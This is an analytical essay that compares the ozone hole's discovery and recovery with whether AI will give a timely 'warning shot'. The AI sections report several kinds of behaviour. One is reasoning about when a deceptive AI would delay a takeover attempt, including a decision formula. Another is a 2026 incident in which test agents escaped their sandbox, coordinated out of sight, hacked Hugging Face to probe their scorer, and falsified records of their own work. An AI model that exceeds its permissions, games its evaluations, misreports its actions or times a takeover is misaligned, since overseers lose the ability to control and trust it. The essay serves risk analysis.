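If ozone loss had grown in proportion to chlorine, the warning would have come about a decade sooner, around the time Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis. Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of the 1991 assessment, put the chlorine loading at 2.5 ppbv in 1980 and 3.0 in 1985. That implies about 2.9 ppbv in 1984, or 2.3 above the natural level, when Halley had lost about 100 DU. The loading reached 2 ppbv, or 1.4 above the natural level, in the early or mid-1970s. A proportional loss at Halley would by then have been about 60 DU (100 × 1.4/2.3), twice the error that Farman and his colleagues allowed for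 in their recent values.

The chemistry of the hole explains some of the difference. The main cycle speeds up with the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration, so the damage starts slowly and then accelerates. But if chlorine monoxide rose in proportion to total chlorine, repeating the calculation with squares still gives a loss of about 45 DU at 2 ppbv, and the Halley measurements show no such loss. The record fits better with a real threshold, such as the one Wofsy and his colleagues suggested, below which the polar clouds release little chlorine.

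When damage begins only past a threshold, the small accidents that many people expect before a large one may not happen. By 1975, observers at Halley had recorded almost twenty years of steady October ozone while chlorine rose, and could reasonably have concluded that the Antarctic ozone layer tolerated chlorine well. A harmless gas would have produced the same readings as a gas just short of the threshold, so the readings gave little information about the danger.

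By then chlorine was already destroying some ozone about 40 kilometres up. But that layer holds little of the atmosphere's ozone, and only specialists could have detected the change.

### Where the years went

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP projected in their 2022 assessment that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 value in about 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If the loss began in about 1978, depletion and recovery will have taken about 88 years.

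| Interval | Length | What mainly set the length |
|---|---|---|
| Loss begins (about 1978) to British paper (May 1985) | About 7 years | Unprocessed readings, faulty data from the South Pole |
| Paper to Ozone Trends Panel's verdict (March 1988) | Nearly 3 years | The hole opens only in spring, and two expeditions were necessary |
| Verdict to end of CFC production in developed countries (January 1996) | Nearly 8 years | Substitutes, cost and negotiation |
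| End of production to the peak over Antarctica (about 2000) | About 4 years | Leaks from old equipment, use in developing countries, slow transport to the stratosphere |
| Peak to recovery (about 2066) | About 66 years | The lifetimes of the gases |

People controlled the first three intervals, which add up to about 18 years, and chlorine kept accumulating during that time. The projected peak of 4.1 ppbv was 2.1 ppbv above the level at which the hole had appeared. Almost half of that excess was already in the air when the British paper came out, and about three-quarters was there by 1990, when governments agreed in London to a phase-out. If faster cuts kept the actual peak below the projection, both shares were larger.

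The first interval was the easiest to shorten. A decline of 3 per cent, or 9 DU, a year from 1976 would have passed the 30 DU margin of error in 1979 or 1980. Weather also changes the values from year to year, so a careful scientist might have waited another year or two. Without a backlog, the Survey could probably have reported the loss three to five years before it did.

The second interval might have been a year shorter at most, if aircraft had flown in 1986 instead of 1987. In the third interval, West Germany showed that some countries could move faster, but the technology panel expected a much earlier date to cost disproportionately more.

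Estimates differ on how much each year of delay set back recovery. By UNEP's rule of thumb, each one delayed the return to 2 ppbv by about five years. Prather and colleagues calculated in more detail that moving the CFC and carbon tetrachloride schedules three years earlier would bring that return seven years earlier, or a little over two years for each year gained. An alarm five years earlier, followed by equally early controls, might therefore have brought recovery 12 to 25 years earlier. But an alarm in 1980 would have come before governments had decided to draft a convention, and just before an administration hostile to regulation took office in Washington, so some of the time gained would probably have been lost.

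The last interval depends on how slowly the air loses CFCs. For total chlorine to fall from 4.1 ppbv back to 2, industrial chlorine has to fall from 3.5 to 1.4 ppbv, which is 40 per cent of its peak. This would take about 48 years (52 × ln 2.5) if all of it were CFC-11, which has a lifetime of 52 years, and about 93 years if all of it were CFC-12. The actual mixture also contains methyl chloroform, which disappears within a few decades, so the total falls faster at first.

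Prather and colleagues also calculated the most that any policy could have achieved from 1993. Under the London terms, they projected that chlorine would fall below 2 ppbv in 2061. (The summary by the panels' chairs gave 2066, so the gaps between scenarios are more reliable than the dates.) If all emissions of these gases had stopped in 1993, including leaks from existing refrigerators and foam, chlorine would have fallen below 2 ppbv in 2042. Stopping all emissions would therefore have shortened the 68-year wait by 19 years, and the other 49 were already unavoidable.

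A complete stop would have lowered the peak by only about 0.2 ppbv, but it would have cut the cumulative excess of chlorine above its 1985 level by 64 per cent. The cumulative excess is a better guide to how much extra ultraviolet radiation people receive. Controls in the 1990s could make the decades of excess chlorine much less severe, but could do much less to shorten them.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

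Ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). At that pace, the rest would take about another fifty years. That is roughly consistent with the 2022 assessment, which expects the ozone layer to recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world if countries keep their present policies. The WMO is due to release the full 2026 assessment at the end of the year.

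WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes on 29 September, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tonnes for 1990 to 2010. Steinbrecht (2026), in *State of the Climate in 2025*, reported above-normal ozone over the middle and high latitudes of the Southern Hemisphere in both 2024 and 2025, by up to 60 Dobson units in 2025.

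In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) gives an average area of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, and a maximum of 27.1 million on 18 September, about 90 per cent of the record set in 2000. The hole was large because of the weather. The atmospheric waves that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September, so the vortex stayed large and cold. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland estimated that, with the chemical levels of 2000, the hole would have been one to two million square miles (roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger.

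The 2026 hole was also shallower than the worst ones. Ozone over the South Pole fell to a minimum of 105 Dobson units (DU), compared with a record low of 92 DU in October 2006, according to *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado.

The size of the hole in any one year therefore does not show whether ozone is recovering. To separate the effect of the treaty from the weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (*Nature*, 2025), used climate models to work out the pattern that falling levels of ozone-depleting gases should leave at each height and in each month, then looked for it in satellite records beginning in 2005. By 2018, about 18 years after the gases had peaked, the pattern had emerged from natural variation with 95 per cent confidence. Detecting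 the recovery took far longer than recognizing the loss because ozone is returning much more slowly than it disappeared.

The treaty exempts CFCs and related chemicals used as feedstock, which factories convert into other substances. Governments assumed that very little escaped, but Reimann (2026) reports that emissions are typically 3.6 per cent of production, compared with 0.5 per cent in the reference case, and that feedstock use is growing. If this continues, it could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of 6 to 11. Susan Solomon, who led the 1986 expedition to McMurdo, said in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) that production has "pretty much ceased" everywhere except for this use.

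### Simulations of a world without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting gases and production grew by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years. Their model calculated chemistry, radiation and winds together, so that ozone loss could change temperatures and circulation, which in turn changed ozone.

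The simulated world loses 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasts all year, and a similar one opens over the Arctic. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation have more than doubled over the northern middle latitudes. By 2065, the midday Sun in a city such as Washington burns skin in about five minutes.

The tropics behave much as Antarctica did. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053, then collapses almost to zero by 2058. Strengthening upward winds cool the air enough for the kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole to begin there too. Someone in that world who relied on tropical measurements would have been reassured for seventy years before ozone collapsed within five, and the gases already in the air would have taken most of a century to clear.

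CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, Velders and colleagues (2007) compared actual emissions with scenarios in which governments had not acted. They estimated that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing emissions equivalent to about ten billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about five times the reduction that the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding targets, sought for 2008 to 2012. The warming effect was larger still in their scenario where nobody had linked CFCs to ozone in 1974.

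Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, also counted the damage that ultraviolet radiation does to plants. Stunted plants take up less carbon, leaving more in the air. In their simulations without the treaty, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. This added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and caused 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming, beyond the warming from the CFCs themselves. The range is wide because the result depends on how strongly ultraviolet radiation slows plant growth, and the simulated doses are far higher than any that plants have experienced outdoors.

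These simulations show how much damage the controls prevented, which is more than the discovery of the hole prevented. They assume that nobody reacts for eighty years, even as ozone disappears over large cities, and some treaty was likely without the hole. A fairer comparison is with a world that kept the 1987 terms or tightened them years later. The 50 per cent cut in the 1987 terms would have left chlorine at 7.2 ppbv in 2060, causing serious ozone losses, though far less than two-thirds.

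### In time, or lucky

Solomon describes the ozone story as a near miss. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), she contrasts the small loss that scientists had forecast with the size of the hole, and says that without action a hole would have covered almost the whole planet by 2050. This is slightly earlier than in the simulation by Newman and colleagues, where the tropics still looked normal in 2050, but the two accounts agree on the outcome. On this reading, the warning came decades before the worst damage would have occurred.

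There is good evidence that governments had time to spare. Even in the simulation without any controls, the global ozone loss was 17 per cent in 2020, 35 years after the British paper. Governments ended most CFC production in developed countries less than eleven years after that paper. Discovering the hole five years later would have meant more skin cancers and a later recovery, but it would not have caused the collapse.

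The ozone hole has opened every spring for more than four decades, and people at middle latitudes have lived with a thinner ozone layer for much of that time. The world avoided worse damage in large part because of circumstances nobody had chosen. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Paul Crutzen concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky". He argued that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem.

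A rough calculation supports him. Industry had added about 1.4 ppbv of chlorine when the Antarctic hole appeared. Bromine is about 60 times as effective per atom, so about 0.023 ppbv of it would have done similar damage. This assumes that the bromine gases last as long as CFCs, which is true of some halons but not others. Prather and colleagues used a lifetime of 77 years for halon-1301 and 11 years for halon-1211.

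If industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the loss might also have begun before anyone was measuring ozone over Antarctica. Dobson was right to accept Halley's low readings of 1956 as normal for Antarctica. But if a hole had already formed, he could have drawn the same conclusion, and the record would have had no years from before the damage to compare with later ones.

Geography also helped. The threshold for severe ozone loss was lowest where the stratosphere was coldest, which happened to be over a continent with almost no inhabitants and a British station with a long ozone record. The most severe local loss therefore came decades before any comparable loss over cities. This offers some support to people who hope for a limited disaster before a general one, although the order of events resulted from the geography of the polar vortex.

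The politics could also have gone worse. Richard Stolarski, who worked out the chlorine reactions in 1973, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

Luck accounted for only part of the margin. Crutzen noted that before 1974 nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine would do to the atmosphere, and that changed because a few chemists asked where CFCs went. In the interview with Drollette, Solomon credits the American consumers who then gave up spray cans over a forecast of a few per cent ozone loss in a century, long before there was a hole to see. Their choice, and the aerosol bans that followed, slowed the build-up of chlorine during the years when Halley's readings were still only on paper.

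## Whether AI will give a warning in time

Many people who worry about AI expect it to go wrong in the same order as the ozone layer did, with a limited failure first and time to react afterwards. Their argument has four premises:

- Failures grow in size as AI systems become more capable, so small ones come before large ones.
- Some failures will be large enough to notice and small enough to survive.
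- These will happen before the point of no return, after which no response could prevent a catastrophe.
- People will read them correctly, as signs of a greater danger from more capable systems.

The warning fails if any one of these conditions is not met. For example, people who notice an AI failure in time but blame the wrong cause suffer the harm and learn little from it.

Human behaviour makes the argument plausible. In the discussion under *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, one commenter pointed out that people constantly deceive one another, although almost none of them could take over the world, and saw no reason to expect AI to be different.

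The same participant later estimated how likely warnings of different sizes were. They gave 95 per cent to a minor warning, which does some damage and reduces trust in a company, and 90 per cent to something comparable to a crime, such as an AI system embezzling money from the company it runs. They gave 60 per cent to major damage that would be huge news, and 20 per cent to a failed attempt to take over the world, mostly because they were unwilling to rule it out. These estimates assumed that there was no sudden jump in capability and that nobody had solved the problem by the time such systems were doing a significant share of the work.

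### Why a capable system might wait

Hubinger thought a warning about deception was unlikely. A deceptive system, in this sense, behaves as its developers wish during training but pursues other aims once it is in use. He was writing about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and he expected the leading systems then to be very similar, perhaps near copies of one another.

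A deceptive system that is unsure of success has a reason to act early only if it might lose its chance by waiting. A rival system might act first, or the developers might replace the deceptive system with one that has different aims. If all the systems have the same aims, neither possibility matters much, because a later attempt by any of them would serve those aims. They could all wait for the best moment and act together, and people might be unable to recover.

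A critic objected that a takeover with no failed attempts before it would require a sudden jump, from systems that could hardly deceive anyone to systems that could coordinate a takeover. Another participant replied that the three abilities involved (taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed) can all improve gradually. If deception and judgement become good enough before the ability to take over does, the first attempt will come only when it is likely to work. Sailors planning a mutiny likewise keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may never see a failed mutiny before the successful one, even though discontent has grown steadily.

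In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Kokotajlo argued that the range of ability between "too stupid" to do frightening damage and "too smart" to fail was very narrow, and that a system inside the range would probably recognize this and hold back.

A short calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds now, and P the chance that it would succeed later. Let s be the chance that the system is still in use later, and h the chance that a replacement would have the same aims. If a failed attempt would put people on guard and so end the chances of later systems too, acting now is better for its aims only when

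p > P × (s + (1 − s) × h)

Suppose P is 0.9 and s is 0.1, so that developers nearly always replace the system before its best chance comes. If replacements have unrelated aims (h = 0), the system does better by acting early once p exceeds 0.09, and about nine in ten attempts at that threshold would fail. If replacements usually have the same aims (h = 0.9), the threshold rises to 0.82, and fewer than one in five would fail. But if a replacement could still try after a failure, with the same chance as before, the system would lose much less by failing, and the threshold with h = 0.9 would be only about 0.05.

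Frequent replacement therefore makes visible failures likely if training does not keep reproducing the same hidden aims, or if a failure would not put people on guard. Hubinger expected the same aims to recur, partly because he thought many organizations would copy methods with known safety problems. The critic asked why misaligned systems should share goals. People are very similar and still fail to cooperate, and even identical systems could come into conflict if each favoured its own success. No one has measured h, and it may differ between training methods.

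The argument covers only deliberate attempts by systems that can judge their chances, not accidents, misuse by people, or systems too weak to hide what they are doing. Hubinger thought developers would catch the weak systems in training and not release them. He compared this to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory without having had Chernobyl.

### Uneven abilities, many systems and slow progress

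AI companies have so far retrained and replaced their models often, and a model can be excellent at one kind of task and poor at another. A dangerous AI may therefore lack the steady aims and good all-round judgement it would need to wait until it could succeed. It may be bad at judging its own chances while being good at whatever makes it dangerous. It might overlook a basic obstacle, make a clumsy attempt and fail in public.

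Such a mistake is more likely when there are many separate systems. Suppose a hundred systems each have a 20 per cent chance of success, and each estimates this chance with a typical error of 15 percentage points. The largest of a hundred random errors is usually about two and a half times the typical one, so the most optimistic system will put its chance at about 58 per cent. The first system to act is therefore likely to have badly overestimated its chance. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A hundred copies of one model would tend to make the same error, and would then all wait or all act.

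Slow or uneven progress also makes a warning more likely. If AI abilities stall for a few years, systems may spend that time in Kokotajlo's narrow range, where they can do serious damage but not win. With faster progress, they might pass through that range in months.

Replies to Kokotajlo's question suggested systems that might act early because of how they work. One does not understand that it depends on a particular machine, and so destroys the machine while carrying out its plan. Another counts only results within the next hour, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Kokotajlo gave about a 5 per cent chance to a system gambling on an escape that it knew would probably fail.

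These replies are convincing for small and medium failures but weaker for a deliberate takeover attempt by a very capable system, which would reveal the most about the danger. The two sides of the 2020 exchange nearly agreed on this. The critic accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but thought this mattered little because lesser failures would already have made people much more careful. The other participant expected lesser failures to make people only moderately more careful.

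### Failures that look harmless

An AI failure small enough to survive may also be too small to be taken seriously. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that early attempts at deception or manipulation will look amateurish and perhaps endearing. Adults laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill them because nearly all children grow up into people who would not do it, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about how AI systems will develop.

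Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People knew it could not carry out its threats, so they made memes about it and set its words to music. Microsoft patched the behaviour as if it were an ordinary bug. When a newer model from another company produced the same persona in 2024, people were already familiar with it.

Gwern compares this to "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept signs of danger because nothing bad has followed. Major industrial accidents usually need several faults to coincide. Suppose an explosion needs four independent faults, each present on one day in ten. Over 10,000 days, all four would coincide about once, but at least one would be present on about 3,400 days. Until the explosion, each of those days seems to be evidence that the plant can tolerate a fault, and the operators have good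 commercial reasons to believe it, so the days are recognized as warnings only when investigators look back.

The steady ozone readings at Halley before the late 1970s could mislead people, because chlorine was still below the level at which a hole forms. But once the hole had opened, it was impossible to mistake for normal variation. AI failures may never become that clear. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Systems that are still too weak to be dangerous might not behave in an unmistakably alarming way.

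### Getting used to it

The same companion piece describes how people get used to each new level of failure. It predicts that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, it will not be news, and that when they later try more competently, people will already be used to such attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

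An event's effect depends on what people compare it with. If each year's worst AI failure does twice the damage of the previous year's, the tenth is about 500 times as bad as the first but only twice as bad as the ninth. The British Antarctic Survey avoided this problem by accident, because its backlog led it to publish years of ozone decline at once. Journalists usually report AI failures one at a time, within days, and there is no agreed normal level to compare them with.

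In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of thinking. He drew on a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. People sitting alone usually reported it, but people sitting with others who ignored it usually did not. He argued that an alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that the others know about the fire too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no event to do the same for general AI, because each sign would leave room for doubt and most people would keep waiting for others to react.

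His argument was mainly about when general AI would arrive, but it also applies to danger. People can raise an alarm too, as the Ozone Trends Panel did for DuPont with its verdict in March 1988. A respected panel on AI could have a similar effect if its members could agree. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt they would, because developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence.

### Drawing the wrong lesson

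Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a disaster people can survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligent one would not give people a chance to stop it. People could then conclude that the problem was criminals with AI tools, or that the system was too stupid to be safe. Either conclusion could support building more capable AI.

Their example of a missed lesson is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Biosecurity experts had worried about leaks from such work for years before COVID-19. Even a small chance that a leak had killed millions would seem to justify a ban, which would have been a small burden because few scientists do this work. But in August 2025 the research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States was moving to stop funding it. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19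 had also made the subject more political.

Three years earlier, Soares (2022) had drawn a similar conclusion in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, which took the weak response to COVID-19 as a reason to expect little from governments after an AI warning. He considered the objection that people may misunderstand what governments would need to do about AI. He also considered the objection that the quality of a response depends on the seniority of the officials who argue for a sensible one. The ozone case gives the second objection some support, because Lee Thomas argued for controls inside the cabinet as head of the EPA.

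A study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others suggests how little sceptics might change their minds. Its sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent, and said they would raise this to 1 per cent if evaluators found a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A series of escalating warnings that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only to 0.25 per cent. Someone who expects governments to react strongly to 100,000 deaths could reasonably think a later catastrophe unlikely, so these answers may not show indifference, but the sceptics would need to be right about how governments would react.

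A shared reaction to a warning is harder when people get their information from different sources. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* notes that algorithms now show different political groups different versions of events. In 1986, French television could show the same films of the ozone hole to much of the country.

*Warning shots a theory*, an essay written after an AI security incident in 2026, disputes that governments need a disaster before they act. It argues that people are inattentive or misinformed rather than indifferent, and that concern had grown very fast since the start of the year. With most other hazards, politicians could wait for a disaster because their own lives were not clearly at stake. The essay's best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments seem to have understood before anyone had set one off.

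Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons early and still competed to build more of them. The United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete disarmament after the Second World War, but never agreed on the details.

A misread warning can also push policy in a useful direction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already favoured a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But a ban justified by a false explanation would be easy to attack once the explanation was shown to be false.

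### A point of no return that passes unseen

A catastrophe can become unavoidable well before it happens. By 1993, the gases already in the air were going to cause about 49 more years of excess chlorine, whatever governments did. Most people could not have noticed this, and those who knew had to calculate it.

AI might reach a point of no return without any dramatic event. Copies of a dangerous system could spread so widely that nobody could recall them, or governments and companies could come to depend on systems so heavily that they could no longer switch them off. People might be content and see no sign of trouble. A warning after that point could be useless even if it were as clear as the ozone hole.

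People who insist on strong evidence are more likely to miss the deadline. One researcher said that an AI system taking control of a data centre would change their mind, but by then it might be too late to act. Suppose the costliest AI failure so far did $10 million of damage and the record doubles every four months. A government that waits for a $10 billion failure will wait ten doublings, or about 40 months, while one that acts at $100 million will wait about 13. Each tenfold increase in the damage a government requires before acting adds another 13 months. Responding takes more time. After the British paper of 1985, developed countries took almost eleven years to end most CFC production.

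The difficulty with this argument is that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Chemists knew the lifetimes of CFCs and could work out how much harm each year of delay would do. No such calculation exists for AI, so a claim that the point is close is as hard to check as a claim that it is far away. The premise that warnings will come in time may be true, but it has the least evidence of the four.

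### How possible events compare

The 2026 paper that set out the eight conditions for a successful warning also applies seven of them to possible events, marking each event as pass, fail or uncertain on each condition. It leaves out the eighth, an available response, because that depends little on the event. The table summarizes the paper's reasoning on timing, attribution and backlash (hostility to further AI development).

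| Event | Timing | Attribution to AI | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in military command | Already happening, in small steps | Secrecy limits who can see it | Unlikely, because armed forces gain from it |
| Much better drone software | Probably the earliest military warning | Clear to specialists, who may see normal progress | Mostly in countries that have fallen behind |
| Armed robots used against civilians | Probably in time, since earlier steps have happened | People may blame robot makers or the police | Uncertain, because robots also spare soldiers |
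| Attack on vital infrastructure | Plausible soon | Fairly easy | Likely to turn into demand for AI in defence |
| AI-aided pandemic | Could use up the time left to act | Very hard | Likely to strengthen the case for AI in medicine |

Habituation is clearest in military command. The American Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse data for commanders, began development in 2017 and now has an estimated 80,000 users. Image recognition made targeting about ten times as fast, and language models then made it five times faster again, about fiftyfold in total. This change took several years and happened mostly out of public view, so it never caused a moment of alarm.

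Footage of an armed robot confronting a person would be much harder to ignore, and decades of films have prepared audiences to find it frightening. But the steps towards it have drawn little reaction. Police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, causing regional outrage but no lasting response. Ukrainian forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and the defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of that year. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent. People who see robots destroyed instead of soldiers killed may want their own army to buy them.

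Drone software would alarm fewer people. If one drone with new software could defeat ten with the old, generals would notice, even if nobody else did. A government that discovered it was behind might want limits, but it might equally try to catch up, and the leading government would see an opportunity.

An attack on infrastructure would be the easiest warning to attribute to AI, since investigators and companies have already traced some cyberattacks to AI systems. It would also disrupt daily life, which made the Colonial Pipeline attack famous. But people might not respond by demanding tighter controls on AI. AI companies argue that the abilities that help attackers are also essential to defenders, though the researchers expect the public to lose patience with this argument if the disruption lasts long enough. If a hostile state carried out the attack during a wider crisis, the public would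 probably direct its anger at that state.

These researchers want an immediate halt to more powerful AI, and their finding that no warning is reliable supports acting now, so their reasoning needs careful scrutiny. But they made their judgements before the events, so later evidence can prove them wrong. They also left out some promising candidates for a warning, including a developer catching its own system copying itself out of the company's computers. Such an event would be easier to attribute than most, because the developer would hold the evidence. It would also harm no one, which might make it easy to forget.

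### An AI-aided pandemic

People discussing an AI warning shot most often have a pandemic in mind, because it would be sudden, unexpected and impossible to ignore, but it would also be the hardest kind of warning shot to trace to AI.

Investigators would first have to show that the disease did not come from nature. They have not settled this for COVID-19, and the geographic origin of the 1918 influenza is still unknown. Unlike the ozone hole, which came back every spring, a pandemic begins once, and the evidence of its first weeks soon disappears.

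Investigators would then have to show that AI had contributed. A germ that someone made with AI's help might look no different from any other, so the evidence would probably have to come from records of what the person asked an AI system. Companies may keep such records only when their safeguards flag a conversation as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to flag it, so the records are most likely to be missing when investigators need them. The company might also prefer to hide what it found, or the person might have used a freely available model for which no company holds records.

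The ozone scientists did not depend on CFC producers for evidence, because they could fly an aircraft into the vortex and measure chlorine monoxide themselves. Evidence about AI misuse would often belong to the company that would lose the most if it became public.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let people catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If this continues, investigators will have less evidence to work with after an incident, just as incidents become more serious. In *Suspicious Minds*, written with Cullen O'Keefe, Winter (2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

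Even a complete record would not settle the matter, because investigators would also have to show that AI made a difference. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the person could not have succeeded without AI, and that 90 per cent of people with the relevant training use AI at work anyway. Proof that the person used AI would raise that chance only to about 32 per cent, and such proof becomes weaker evidence as AI becomes more common. Scientists in 1987 had much stronger evidence, because the air over Antarctica held more chlorine monoxide than natural sources could produce. The equivalent for AI would be proof that someone had done something entirely beyond their own abilities.

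The public might blame AI without waiting for proof. That blame could be enough for a national law passed in anger, but it would be a weak basis for an international agreement that takes years to negotiate.

A severe pandemic would also use up time, because governments would spend a year or more on hospitals, vaccines and the economy while AI companies could go on developing new systems with little interruption. If the point of no return was near, the world might pass it during the pandemic.

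Finally, researchers would probably use AI to look for treatments and watch for the next outbreak, and each success would make limits on AI harder to defend. If the person had got around a model's safeguards, companies could argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, that a more intelligent model would have recognized the request and refused it. A government that accepted this argument would respond to the pandemic by helping companies build more capable AI.

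## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 compared with the ozone hole

Three real events can now replace the imagined ones. In 2025 hackers ran a spying operation largely through an AI model. In July 2026 AI agents broke into a company unrelated to their task. In December 2026 two AI companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Nobody knows yet how governments will ultimately respond, so the events' grades on the four tests are provisional. It also means hindsight cannot distort these grades, as it may have distorted the ozone hole's.

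### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through part of its systems and that AI agents had run the whole attack. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that the agents were its own. They had got out of the closed environment where it was testing how well several of its models could hack.

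The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August after three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them, at most about 6 per cent, found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

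Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out the correct answers by another route, but they believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. They therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not in fact make this check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's result.

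OpenAI's own figures support the link with impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)).

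The models' motive affects how alarming the event is. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding the test's solutions, which sounds like cheating on an exam. By METR's account, the agents were also trying to deceive whoever graded the test. They researched ways to alter the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained false entries, though all the falsification was small in scale.

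### One event, several lessons

Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported the news for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle a day after OpenAI's announcement, drawing on three news agencies. News of the ozone hole took nearly six months to get from *Nature* to the *New York Times*.

People agreed less about what the incident meant. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed. The company promised stronger safeguards, and had already argued in July that security teams need such models for defence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that AI safety requires open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. Each lesson suited the business of the company that drew it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, described a different discussion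 about whether METR's findings should push lawmakers to create ways to pace the development of the most advanced models. The ozone hole left less room for such disagreement, because once scientists had blamed chlorine, any remedy had to involve less of it.

Some officials also got a basic fact wrong. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. Someone who thinks the company's mistake was releasing a dangerous product will want checks before release, which would not have applied to a test inside the company.

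The damage was also small enough to forget. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but saw no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

### Who could trace the attack

Hugging Face's records of more than 17,000 events showed that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were. The company could not tell whether they ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a model that anybody could download. It reported the attack to the police and published what it knew.

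OpenAI found the cause through an alert about something else. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network, and the next day its staff connected this to Hugging Face. The public learned the cause ten days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, whereas scientists needed 34 months to trace the ozone hole to CFCs. But if OpenAI had missed the alert or kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it.

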